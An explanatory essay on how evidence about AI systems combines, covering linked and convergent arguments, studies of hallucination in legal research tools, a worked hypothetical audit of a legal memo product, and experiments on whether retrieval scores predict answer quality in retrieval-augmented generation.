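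Malcolm Acock's version compares the joint support with the sum of the separate amounts. It gives the right results for the table. The convergent studies raise the probability of $H$ by 0.25 and 0.30 separately, more in total than the 0.42 they raise it by together, while the two parts of the chain don't raise it at all separately but raise it by 0.32 together. But if the probability of $H$ had started at 0.01, the same convergent studies would raise it by about 0.02 and 0.03 separately and by 0.10 together, so they would count as linked under Acock's test. The test fails here because it measures support by differences in probability. Logarithms of the likelihood ratios add up exactly for independent studies, whatever the starting probability, so an evaluator who wants a test of this kind should add those.

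Walton concludes that the tests are only "ancillary diagnostic indicators", to use alongside the argument's form, wording and context. Goddu replies that Walton never explains how to decide when these indicators conflict. Others doubt that there is always a right answer. Yu (2025), in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, says that a reader can reasonably take the swimming argument either way, and *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014) allows that there may be no fact about whether a given argument is linked or convergent. Goddu (2006) argues against drawing the distinction at all.

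Goddu argues in part that people can evaluate an argument without the distinction. They check whether the premises are sufficient for the conclusion and whether each premise is acceptable. If one is not, they drop it and check sufficiency again, which is the removal test without the labels. Goddu seems right that the labels add little when deciding whether a claim survives. They are more useful for deciding what to examine next, because a chain can fail where its steps join and convergent studies can share a source of error. Walton's own reason for the distinction was also practical, because a critic needs to know whether refuting one premise is enough. In the table, discrediting the complaints review still leaves the claim at 0.80, whereas discrediting the first step of the chain returns it to 0.50.

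Yu and Zenker's main objection is that every one of the tests requires a judgment of an argument's strength, which analysts are supposed to make only after identifying its structure. This is less of a problem for AI evaluations than for everyday arguments, because studies describe their methods in writing. An auditor can often learn from that description whether one study used another's result as an input, and then use the removal test to check what that input contributed.

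### Where the removal test misleads

A sound chain can seem unnecessary when there is also direct evidence for the final claim. Suppose the hospital has the chain from the table, which gives 0.82 by itself, and a direct sample of letters with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the sample's errors are independent of the chain's, the combined probability is 0.95. Without the earlier result, the chain contributes nothing, but the sample still leaves $H$ at 0.80, so a hospital with a standard of 0.75 would conclude that it never needed the earlier result. But if the hospital first sets the direct sample aside, removing the earlier result lowers $H$ from 0.82 to 0.50. The chain was therefore adequate support by itself, and the hospital would need it if someone found a fault in the sample.

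Goddu gives a more extreme case, an argument from 10,000 observations of black ravens to the colour of the next one. He supposes that losing any one observation makes no difference but that losing two leaves too little support. Someone who removed each observation on its own would find that the argument could do without it. The same could happen with a safety claim that rests on 20 small tests, so an auditor who finds that no single test matters should also try removing them in groups.

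The opposite mistake is to assume that a result supports a conclusion because the conclusion depends on it. Suppose the managers argue only from the exam score and the review study. Their conclusion fails without the score, so the removal test suggests composition. But if the product usually fails at searching the patient's record, which the exam never tests, the score is weak evidence about the drafts, and the managers should not have put $M$ at 0.9. Removing the score would lower their confidence from 0.82 to 0.50, but the evidence never justified more than 0.50.

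Walton's tests have the same weakness. As Yu and Zenker point out, an analyst who asks whether support becomes insufficient must presuppose that it was sufficient before. Goddu considers fixing this by assuming, for the sake of the test, that the premises are sufficient even when they aren't. He then gives the example of arguing that Aristotle was born in Rome because crocodiles make safe pets for children and surfing is popular in Winnipeg in January. Nobody can tell how removing one premise would affect the support, because nobody knows what would have to be true for the premises to support the conclusion at all. An auditor therefore has to check whether the results together support the final claim before running the removal test, since a "no" means composition only if the full argument works.

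### When agreement between studies counts

The figure of 0.92 for convergence came from multiplying two likelihood ratios, which is legitimate only if the studies are independent in a particular sense. Among cases where $H$ is true, the result of one study must give no information about the result of the other, and the same must hold among cases where $H$ is false. Without that assumption, the rule for results $E_1$ and $E_2$ is

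$$\frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_1, E_2 \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, H)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg H)}$$

The last factor is the strength of the second result for someone who already knows the first. In the table it is 4. If the studies overlap so much that the factor falls to 2, the combined probability is 0.86 instead of 0.92. If the second study only repeats the first, the factor is 1, and the probability stays at 0.75.

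Studies that are independent in this sense can still agree often, because accurate studies of the same fact usually agree. The question is how likely they are to agree when the claim is false. Two medical exams written from one textbook will both give a high score to a model that has memorised the book, whether or not it knows medicine. Reynolds's audit therefore checks for shared question templates, training runs and development choices as well as shared cases and graders. *MetaRigor* applies the same principle to its sample sizes by counting a review as one independent sample even if it appears in the tests of several stages.

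The questionnaire study that is Reynolds's example of convergence may contain this kind of overlap. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on sexism, racism and moral values. Theory predicted three links, including one between sexism and racism scores. Models that placed more value on authority scored higher for benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection (rank correlation .43). Models that placed more value on fairness scored lower for hostile sexism, the view that women try to control men (−.37).

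The researchers then gave the models practical tasks. They asked for reference letters for 24 men and 24 women and counted the words that fit gender stereotypes. They asked where to live in ten American cities on behalf of white and Black users, and compared how prosperous the recommended neighbourhoods were. They also asked for advice on moral dilemmas. They excluded one model because it did not follow the task instructions well enough, which left 16.

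This comparison includes models with a range of earlier scores, which a single frozen system can't provide, so it allows the variation test. Models with different questionnaire scores behaved differently, but for sexism and racism the relation was negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score, yet its letters for women were full of words about warmth and kindness. For the moral values, the correlations were negative or only weakly positive.

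Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people may trigger a model's guardrails, the training that steers it away from offensive answers, while a request for a reference letter may not. If so, that training would lower a model's scores on both the sexism and racism questionnaires, and the scores would agree partly because they share a source of error. The answer format may be another shared source of error. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items.

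The agreement was also weaker evidence than it looked. With 17 models, a rank correlation needs an absolute value of almost .5 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the three reaches that. The models also come from only about five families, so they are not 17 independent cases.

The evidence on behaviour also has limits. The list of "communal" words, which the researchers treat as typical of letters about women, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Pronouns alone can therefore make a letter about a woman look more stereotyped, by an amount that depends on how often a model uses them. This could distort the ranking for sexism. The housing task does not have this flaw, and its ranking also conflicted with the questionnaire's, so the negative result for racism is more convincing than the one for sexism. However, each trait had only one task, and Jung and colleagues note that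 others, such as racial stereotypes in creative writing, remain to be studied.

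## Legal research tools and the memos lawyers review

In late 2023 and early 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate American legal research, began selling tools that answer lawyers' questions with a language model. A New York lawyer had already faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT made up. To address such false output, known as hallucinations, both companies used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the tool searches a database of real legal documents and the model writes an answer from the results. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on the trusted content in Westlaw, its legal database.

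Both companies based a claim about the tool's output on a fact about one component, the database. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which set out to test that inference, reports that neither company had published evidence for it.

### What the researchers measured

The researchers compiled 202 legal questions and registered them before the study began, so that nobody could accuse them of picking questions the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 concerned law that differed between courts or had recently changed, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers put the questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and to two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they asked GPT-4, which had no database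 to search.

They marked the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its key facts. A separate marker, working only from the written instructions, agreed with the original marks on 85% of 48 sampled answers. The rounded results were as follows.

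| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI in the last column mainly because it so often failed to give a full answer. Excluding incomplete answers, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about a fifth of its responses and each of the Thomson Reuters tools in about 45%. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, so retrieval probably helped, but not as much as advertised.

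A legal research tool can search a reliable database and still give a false answer. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real case, with a real citation, that a different judge had decided. The tools also failed at different stages. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's tool more often found useful documents and then misread them. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations, compared with 28% for Lexis+ AI.

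### The vendors' replies and newer results

The first version of the study left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access. A company spokesperson then complained in Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it wasn't built for, and that the Westlaw tool was the right one. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) criticized the researchers for quoting an executive's remark that retrieval cuts hallucinations "to nearly zero", because he was talking about the Westlaw tool, which they hadn't tested. Thomson Reuters then gave them access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated on a third of the questions.

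Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, replied for Thomson Reuters that the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests on the kinds of question customers ask, and that the study included kinds they rarely or never ask. In Reynolds's terms this is a mismatch of population, and Magesh and colleagues partly concede it. They deliberately chose hard questions and say their figures do not estimate how often the tools hallucinate in everyday use. Both sets of figures could be right. Dahn doesn't provide the questions or define accuracy, so an outsider can't tell how much of the gap comes from the questions and how much from how the answers were marked.

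LexisNexis's defence, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, concerned the outcome. It says that the company promises "not perfection" but that linked citations are free of hallucination. If that means only that each link leads to a real document, the answer about Judge Wilgarten does not break the promise.

These objections limit how a firm can use the figures of 17% and 33%, but they don't justify the advertising. A claim that a tool avoids hallucinations is false if the tool hallucinates often on a reasonable set of legal questions. A firm that wants to know how often a tool will give it wrong answers has to test the tool on questions from its own work.

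The figures are also old. The tools gave these answers between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of its product soon afterwards. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the few studies of legal AI as snapshots of particular tools on particular tasks, and notes that new studies appear slowly while the field changes quickly.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* is a newer measurement, using answers from July 2025. Law firms supplied 200 research questions with model answers, and lawyers and law librarians marked the responses without knowing who produced them. Three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT were between 78% and 81% accurate. Lawyers working without AI scored 71%, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). But LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the results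 don't show whether their tools have improved. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and one did, so the published scores may be flattering. Each question specified the jurisdiction to search, and Vals AI acknowledges that the test may therefore not have fully measured the products' ability to find sources.

Vals AI compared lawyers who did not use AI with AI tools working on their own. Neither Vals AI nor Magesh and colleagues examined the documents a law firm sends out after a lawyer has corrected a tool's draft. Lawyers do not always make those corrections. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

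### Why a fifth of the memos can be wrong

Reynolds describes a hypothetical firm that has good exam and review results but still sends out bad memos. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the texts needed to answer them. A product built on the model searches a database and drafts research memos, and lawyers following written instructions catch 99% of the fabricated citations in the drafts. But on 20% of requests, the product's search misses a controlling case (a decision that governs the question). The remaining citations are all real, so the lawyers can't tell from them that anything is missing, and their instructions don't include repeating the search. As a result, one memo in five goes out with a serious defect, even though both results are correct.

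A manager might multiply the two percentages and conclude that 0.90 × 0.99, or 89%, of memos are sound. The rule behind such a calculation is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

where $A$ and $B$ concern the same case. Here the 90% is a share of exam questions and the 99% is a share of fabricated citations, so the product is not a share of memos. Multiplying the failure rates instead gives 0.10 × 0.01, which suggests that 99.9% of memos are sound. The true figure is at most 80%. It would still be at most 80% if the model had a perfect exam score and the lawyers caught every fabricated citation. If the search missed a controlling case on half of all requests, both calculations would give the same answers as before. The rate of omissions is a separate quantity, and someone has to measure it.

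Reynolds compares this to Magesh and colleagues' finding that more than 60% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were incomplete. The comparison seems wrong because the "incomplete" answers were refusals and answers without sources, which a lawyer can see. Magesh and colleagues marked a partly correct answer as correct even if it did not fully address the question, so an answer that left out a controlling case could be counted as accurate. The study therefore doesn't measure how often answers had omissions.

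The researchers also made a more relevant observation, that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and leaves out cases that the database flags as bad law. A lawyer who checked every citation in such an answer could find nothing wrong. Misused citations are easier to catch because the reviewer can read the cited case. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described reading cases cited by the Westlaw and Lexis tools and finding that they did not support the stated point.

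To close the gap, Reynolds proposes that the firm list the controlling authorities without using the product, count omissions as defects, and have reviewers check each memo against the list or run a fresh search. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) likewise argues that evaluators should look at the authorities a model omits as well as those it cites.

### An audit of an Ontario research assistant

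Reynolds then works through a full audit with invented results. An employment-law group in Ontario is considering a product that searches the firm's legal database and drafts one-page memos. The group wants to use it for two kinds of request: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how long the reasonable notice period is likely to be. A lawyer will review every memo line by line. The developer can cite a high legal-reasoning score for the underlying model.

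The argument from that score to a decision has seven links.

| Link | From | To | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exam questions already scored | New questions written under the same rules | Whole question templates held back; checks for contamination |
| 2 | Exam performance | Draft memos for the firm's requests | A sample of real requests, marked against independent authority lists |
| 3 | Drafts | Memos after review | The same memos marked before and after review |
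| 4 | Ordinary search results | Results with similar but irrelevant cases added | A test with such cases, kept out of product tuning |
| 5 | Termination-clause requests | Reasonable-notice requests | A separate sample of each |
| 6 | The current version | A later version or work period | A later sample, and a new test after any major change |
| 7 | Measured defects and review costs | Permission to use the product | A comparison of possible policies under the firm's stated values |

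The firm develops its instructions and marking rules on older files. It then freezes the product and tests it on 200 later requests of each kind, one from each client file. Before the product writes anything, two supervising lawyers independently list the controlling authorities for each request and then settle their differences, so that the product's search results don't define what counts as a complete answer.

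The product drafts two memos for each request, one from its ordinary search results and one from the same results after testers have placed irrelevant cases near the top. Different lawyers review the two drafts. Markers score each memo before and after review without knowing which version they are reading. A memo is defective if a citation doesn't lead to a source, if a cited passage doesn't support the point, or if the memo omits an authority on the list.

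The firm decides in advance to accept a defect rate of up to 3% after review, but no unresolvable citations in a final memo, however good the other results are. A claim is supported if the 95% upper bound on the defect rate is below 3% and no unresolvable citation remains. It is defeated if the 95% lower bound is above 3% or such a citation remains, and it is unresolved in all other cases.

| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective after review | 95% bound | Red-line errors | Verdict |
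|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38/200 | 1/200 | upper 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, altered | 46/200 | 2/200 | upper 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary | 52/200 | 18/200 | lower 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice, altered | 61/200 | 24/200 | lower 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |

The upper bound is the defect rate at which so few defects would turn up only 5% of the time. For one defect in 200 memos, it is the value of $p$ that solves

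$$(1-p)^{200} + 200\,p\,(1-p)^{199} = 0.05$$

which is 0.0235. With two defects it rises to 0.0311, so a single memo separates "supported" from "unresolved". Had the firm planned for 208 requests and still found only two defects, the altered condition would have passed. The test is also hard to pass. A product whose reviewed memos were truly defective 1% of the time would produce more than one defect in 200, and so miss the standard, about 60% of the time. An "unresolved" verdict is therefore weak evidence against the product.

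Review reduced the number of defective termination-clause memos from 38 to 1, or by 97%, but reduced the number of defective reasonable-notice memos by only 65%. If the firm had combined the two kinds, it would have found a reduction of 79% and predicted about 8 defective termination-clause memos and 11 defective reasonable-notice memos, instead of 1 and 18. Request type is an effect modifier here, and the firm can see this only because it kept the samples separate.

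### Why the local study replaces the exam score

The supported claim covers reviewed memos on termination clauses, from this version of the product, under this review procedure. The evidence for it is the local study, which found 1 defective memo in 200. That result would support the claim equally well if the developer had never published an exam score, so by the removal test the study has replaced the benchmark as evidence.

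It hasn't confirmed the benchmark either, because results from one frozen product can't show whether exam scores predict defects. Reynolds therefore marks link 2 as unresolved, even though the firm now knows how many drafts were defective. He acknowledges that the score might still help a firm choose which products to test.

To make the score a premise, someone would have to test several distinct systems on the same requests and record each system's exam score and its rate of each kind of defect before and after review. They could check whether higher scores go with fewer defective drafts, and whether reviewers are equally good at catching a given kind of defect whichever system wrote the draft. The second check matters because of the screening-off condition. Magesh and colleagues' breakdown of causes suggests that this condition could fail in practice, since a reviewer who reads the cited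 cases may notice a misreading more easily than a failed search.

Products built on the same model would not count as fully separate systems, because they would share an exam score even if their defect rates differed. Westlaw's tool, for example, appears to run on GPT-4, yet it hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database. The testers would also have to test the relation they found on systems they had not used to find it. Vals AI's study used part of this design by having four products answer the same questions, but their accuracy scores were within three points of each other and no lawyer reviewed their answers.

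### The firm's standards and the scope of its claims

Reynolds invented the results, so they show how an audit sorts claims but are not evidence of how well any real product works. The firm also set its own standards, and different ones would change some of the findings. With a tolerance of 2%, the supported claim would become unresolved, and with 4%, both termination-clause claims would pass. The reasonable-notice claims would fail at any tolerance, because unresolvable citations rule them out whatever the defect rate.

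Under the red line, a firm that tests more memos is more likely to reject the same product. If one final memo in 1,000 contains an unresolvable citation, a test of 200 memos has an 18% chance of finding at least one, and a test of 1,000 has a 63% chance. If a test of 200 finds none, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Reynolds is right to call the red line a constraint on the decision and not a measurement, but a firm that adopts one should set its sample size with these effects in mind.

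The audit makes four comparisons, each with a 5% risk of wrongly supporting a claim, so a firm that authorizes whatever passes could face a risk of up to 20% of making at least one such error. Reynolds says a firm that needs protection against this should register stricter bounds in advance. He also notes that the simple bounds treat the memos as independent, whereas a real study would have to allow for the same lawyers reviewing many of them.

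An evaluator can also make a failing claim pass by narrowing it after seeing the results. Suppose most of the 18 defective reasonable-notice memos concerned senior managers. The firm could redefine its claim to exclude managers, recount the same memos and report a rate below 3%, but it would have chosen the new definition to fit those memos. Reynolds permits a narrower policy, such as using the product only to suggest searches on reasonable-notice files, if the firm named it beforehand. If the firm chooses a definition afterwards, it needs to test it on new requests. Even a valid narrow claim may cover too few requests to justify the cost of review.

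The full design takes considerable work, since it requires authority lists for 400 requests and the review of 800 drafts, each marked twice. Reynolds suggests that a smaller firm could audit some closed files, run the product alongside ordinary work without relying on it, and keep a log of errors. This would support only a narrower and more conditional permission, and the risk of omitted authorities would remain on record as unresolved.

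## Retrieval scores and answer quality

Retrieval-augmented generation, the method used by the legal research tools, has two components. The retriever finds passages relevant to a question, and the generator, a language model, uses them to write the answer.

Poor retrieval contributed to almost half of the hallucinations that Magesh and colleagues found in Lexis+ AI, so a developer who wants better answers may start by looking for a better retriever. Scoring the passages each retriever finds takes less work than generating and marking answers for every candidate. A developer who does this relies on the reasoning that better judgments of evidence lead to a better choice of retriever, which leads to better answers.

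Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026) tested this reasoning experimentally in *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* and found that success at one step did not reliably lead to success at the next. They call this the "validity-composition problem", meaning that evidence that supports using an evaluation for one purpose doesn't automatically support the next inference or decision based on it.

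### Changing what counts as a good passage

Researchers usually compare retrievers on a test collection, a set of questions and documents with judgments of which passages are relevant to each question. But a relevant passage can be useless for answering the question. For example, if the question is whether a drug shortens COVID-19 infections, a passage on the drug's history is relevant but doesn't help answer it.

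Ghosh and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 grade passages for answer support, from 0 (no evidence towards an answer) to 3, after another model had split each passage into separate claims. A passage that the collection's own judgments marked as relevant kept its credit only if it got a 2 or 3. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, fewer than a fifth of the relevant passages passed. The researchers then rescored the same search results, from ten or eleven systems per collection, with a standard measure called nDCG@10. It adds up the credit for the top ten passages, giving less weight to lower positions:

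$$\mathrm{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $g_i$ is the credit for the passage in position $i$. Dividing by the total for the best possible ordering gives nDCG@10.

The new judgments changed the ranking of systems on all five collections, and changed which system ranked first on four of them. The table reports the change as Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of systems and −1 if they disagree on every pair. On TREC-COVID, a collection of questions about the pandemic, 14 of 45 pairs swapped order, so tau is 1 − 2 × 14/45 = 0.378.

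| Collection | Pairs reversed | Kendall's tau | p against random removal | Exposure spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 14 of 45 | 0.378 | 0.0243 | 33.9 |
| SciFact | 10 of 45 | 0.556 | 0.3120 | 5.5 |
| TREC-DL 2019 | 10 of 55 | 0.636 | 0.4783 | 5.4 |
| NFCorpus | 6 of 45 | 0.733 | 0.1097 | 7.1 |
| TREC-DL 2020 | 7 of 55 | 0.746 | 0.2108 | 5.3 |

A ranking can also change because fewer judgments remain. As a control, Ghosh and colleagues removed the same number of relevant judgments at random for each question and relevance grade, and repeated this 100,000 times. Answer support reordered the systems more than random removal usually did on only one collection, TREC-COVID. On the other four, the new ranking may reflect only the loss of judgments.

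Ghosh and colleagues attribute the difference to exposure, the share of a system's original DCG@10 that came from passages that failed the answer-support test. The amount of data lost doesn't explain it, since NFCorpus lost 81% of its relevant judgments and TREC-COVID only 57%. Suppose one retriever earns 10 points, 5 of them from failing passages, and another earns 9, with 1 from failing passages. The first leads by 10 to 9, but trails by 5 to 8 once points from those passages are removed. If both had lost half their points, their order would have stayed the same. On TREC-COVID, exposure was 47.5% for the retriever Contriever and 13.6% for SPLADE-v3, a spread of 33.9 percentage points. No other collection had a spread above 7.1.

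The TREC-COVID result is not strong by itself. If answer support had no special effect on any of five independent collections, there would still be about a 12% chance of getting at least one p-value as low as 0.0243. The exposure figures make the result more believable because they show how the reordering could have happened. Ghosh and colleagues also report that the rankings changed whichever of three automated judges graded the passages, but this adds little because random removal changes rankings too.

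### Training and choosing a retriever

A changed ranking is useful only if it helps someone build or choose a better system. Ghosh and colleagues first used the grades to train a small model that reorders search results, using examples of good and bad passages. They separated the bad passages with no useful evidence from those with partial evidence, and in one version gave the second group 1.5 times the weight. The control used the same number of bad passages from the same search results, but without this distinction. In six comparisons across three collections, nDCG@10 changed by between −0.0035 and +0.0072, and every confidence interval included zero. Since the comparison varied only the bad examples, it doesn't rule out a benefit from using answer support elsewhere in training.

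The next experiment is closer to a decision a developer would face. Ghosh and colleagues took 18 topics (detailed questions) and the search results of 11 retrievers, one from each team, from TREC RAG 2025, a public competition. Gemma3-27B wrote an answer for every combination of topic and retriever. Qwen3-30B compared each answer with a list of facts that a good answer should contain, and scored it by the share of the vital facts it fully supported. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same answers separately.

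When retrieval was scored by ordinary relevance judgments, the retrieval scores and Qwen's marks ranked 34 of the 55 pairs of retrievers in the same order. When it was scored by answer support, the number was 37, or 39 with Claude's marks, but neither increase was statistically reliable.

But a developer usually wants only one retriever, and a ranking of retrievers can improve in the middle without putting a better one at the top. The researchers therefore divided the topics into five groups. For each group, they chose the retriever that scored best on the other four, once by relevance and once by answer support, and compared the answers generated from the two retrievers' passages on the group left out. They ran the comparison with two sets of instructions to the generator. Both required it to use only the supplied passages and to cite them. The second, called Coverage-Disciplined, also encouraged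 it to include more of the passages' distinct facts and to report disagreements between passages.

| Instructions | Marks from | Change in share of vital facts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Qwen | −0.0065 | −0.0617 to +0.0497 |
| Standard | Claude | +0.0018 | −0.0235 to +0.0260 |
| Coverage-Disciplined | Qwen | +0.0583 | +0.0202 to +0.1069 |
| Coverage-Disciplined | Claude | +0.0324 | +0.0072 to +0.0588 |

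Choosing retrievers by answer support made no clear difference to the answers under the standard instructions, even though the two methods chose different retrievers in four of the five groups. Under the other instructions, it improved the answers by both sets of marks. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the value of the judgments depends on how the generator uses the evidence.

That is plausible, but the data support it only weakly. The researchers report no direct test of the difference between the instructions, and the intervals overlap. With Qwen's marks, the interval for the standard instructions extends to a gain of almost 0.05. The positive result also comes from the Coverage-Disciplined instructions, which the researchers had already decided not to use as their main condition. Those instructions had lowered the share of vital facts by 0.027 on four trial topics, so the researchers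 kept the standard ones, following a rule they had set in advance. A developer who followed the same rule would have seen no clear benefit from answer support.

### Predicting answers on new topics

Retrieval scores could still be useful as forecasts. Using the same topics and retrievers, Ghosh and colleagues fitted a line relating retrieval scores to answer quality on 17 topics and used it to predict the 18th, repeating this for each topic. They measured success with

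$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y$ is an answer's mark, $\hat{y}$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average mark. Perfect predictions score 1, and a negative value means that the predictions were worse than using the average every time.

Under the standard instructions with Qwen's marks, $R^2$ was −0.073 for relevance scores, −0.080 for answer-support scores and −0.080 for both together. The researchers repeated the analysis with other generators, automated judges and instructions, and $R^2$ was below zero for all 60 straight-line models. Curved models did hardly any better, with no $R^2$ above 0.007.

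Retrieval scores may still have some predictive value despite these figures. The models could not use any answers from the topic they were predicting, so they had to estimate its difficulty from the other topics. Suppose a model ignored retrieval and always predicted the average of the other 17 topics. If answers varied only between topics, it would miss each topic's average by 18/17 of that topic's distance from the overall average, and its $R^2$ would be 1 − (18/17)² = −0.12. If answers varied only within topics, its $R^2$ would be zero. Values around −0.07 fall between the two, so they could come from useless retrieval scores or from scores that help a little in comparing retrievers on the same topic.

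The comparison between models avoids this problem, because an error about a topic's difficulty affects all of them equally. Adding answer-support scores to relevance scores improved the predictions in only 4 of 20 conditions, so there is little sign that answer support predicts anything that relevance doesn't.

### Better evidence and two verdicts on the answers

Ghosh and colleagues then changed the evidence directly. For each topic, they took the passages from the retriever that ordinary relevance judgments would have selected and removed those that failed the answer-support test. They filled the gaps with lower-ranked passages that passed, up to 20 passages or a fixed length. In the control, they removed the same number of passages at random, matched as closely as possible to the failed passages in relevance, rank and length. They made 20 random versions for each topic and averaged the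 results.

To check whether the filter improved the evidence, two people read a sample of passages without knowing the automated grades. Of 15 passages that the filter had kept and a random version had removed, both readers judged 14 to contain useful evidence. Of 15 that the filter had removed and the random version had kept, one reader judged 11 useful and the other 12.

The researchers treat this as human confirmation that the filter worked. The difference favors the filter, but it is only two or three passages, and Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives p-values of 0.60 and 0.33. Most of the passages the filter discarded were also useful. GPT-4.1 seems to have graded too strictly. In another part of the check, the two readers found useful evidence in 10 and 11 of 14 passages that all three automated judges had rejected.

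When Qwen marked the answers, the filtered evidence raised the share of vital facts by 0.0289 compared with the control (95% interval 0.0051 to 0.0518), and answers improved on 13 of the 18 topics. Two other measures of the answers showed no reliable gain. When Claude marked the same answers, the effect was −0.0003 (−0.0162 to 0.0173), with eight topics better, nine worse and one tied. The effect had the same direction under both sets of marks for only eight topics, and effect sizes had a correlation of 0.258 across topics.

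This disagreement is probably more than noise. The two estimates differ by 0.029, with a standard error of about 0.013 by a rough calculation from the intervals and the correlation. But the study doesn't establish which grader is closer to the truth, because nobody marked the answers by hand. Correcting either grader's errors would require human marks on a sample of answers. Claude's result also doesn't show that better evidence fails to improve answers, since the filter may have improved the evidence only slightly.

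### Studies in which retrieval tracked the answers

Earlier work gave more reason for optimism. *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) introduced eRAG, a method in which the generator answers the question from each passage alone, and the answer's score becomes that passage's label. eRAG then combines the labels into a score for the full list of passages.

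On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the best eRAG score had a Kendall's tau of 0.529 with the quality of answers written from all 50 passages. The best score based on whether each passage contained the correct answer had a tau of 0.361. The tau was 0.216 for human relevance labels and 0.060 for labels from another language model. eRAG also correlated most strongly with answer quality on the four other datasets, which included fact-checking and conversation.

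eRAG avoids several mismatches by design. The same generator produces both the passage labels and the final answers, on the same questions, and the same measure scores them. Using the same generator matters because, as *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports, the passages that help one model don't necessarily help another. Ghosh and colleagues had one model grade the passages, a second write the answers and two more mark them.

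This close match also limits what eRAG can show. It requires the correct answers in advance, so it is a less computationally demanding version of a direct test, not a forecast for new questions. Each reported correlation is also calculated across questions for a single retriever. If the generator can answer a question without the retrieved passages, every passage still gets a good label and the final answer gets a good mark, so some of the agreement may reflect easy questions. Salemi and Zamani did not test whether choosing a retriever by its eRAG score gives better answers on new questions. Ghosh and colleagues did run such a test for answer support.

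A later paper, *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025), did not reproduce eRAG's advantage. For each question, the researchers assembled ten sets of five passages and checked whether a score ranked sets that led to correct answers first, sets that led the model to decline to answer second, and sets that led to wrong answers last. Across six language models and five datasets, the rank correlation ranged from −0.13 to 0.44 for eRAG and from 0.24 to 0.75 for nDCG with ordinary relevance labels. nDCG had the higher correlation in all 30 combinations of model and dataset.

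Comparing sets of passages for the same question removes the effect of easy questions, which may explain part of the reversal. But this design also favoured relevance labels, because an answer could count as correct only if at least one of the five passages was relevant, and half of the sets contained none. The labels therefore partly determined the outcome they were supposed to predict. Trappolini and colleagues attribute the reversal to eRAG's use of word overlap to mark answers and its neglect of distracting passages.

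Their evidence on distraction is more direct. When a model received one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones, its accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower when the irrelevant passages were highly distracting than when they were not. Traditional retrieval measures would give both sets the same score. Good passages can also repeat one another and may leave out something important, a limitation that Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge in their own grades.

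Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, scored retrieved passages by how many required facts they covered together, with less credit for repetition. They compared 15 retrievers on each of two text collections. On the collection with the more complex questions, retrievers' average coverage scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the average coverage of the answers when the generator made a single search. The correlation was only 0.29 in a system that wrote its own follow-up searches. The passages such a system ends up using differ from the ones on which the retriever was scored.

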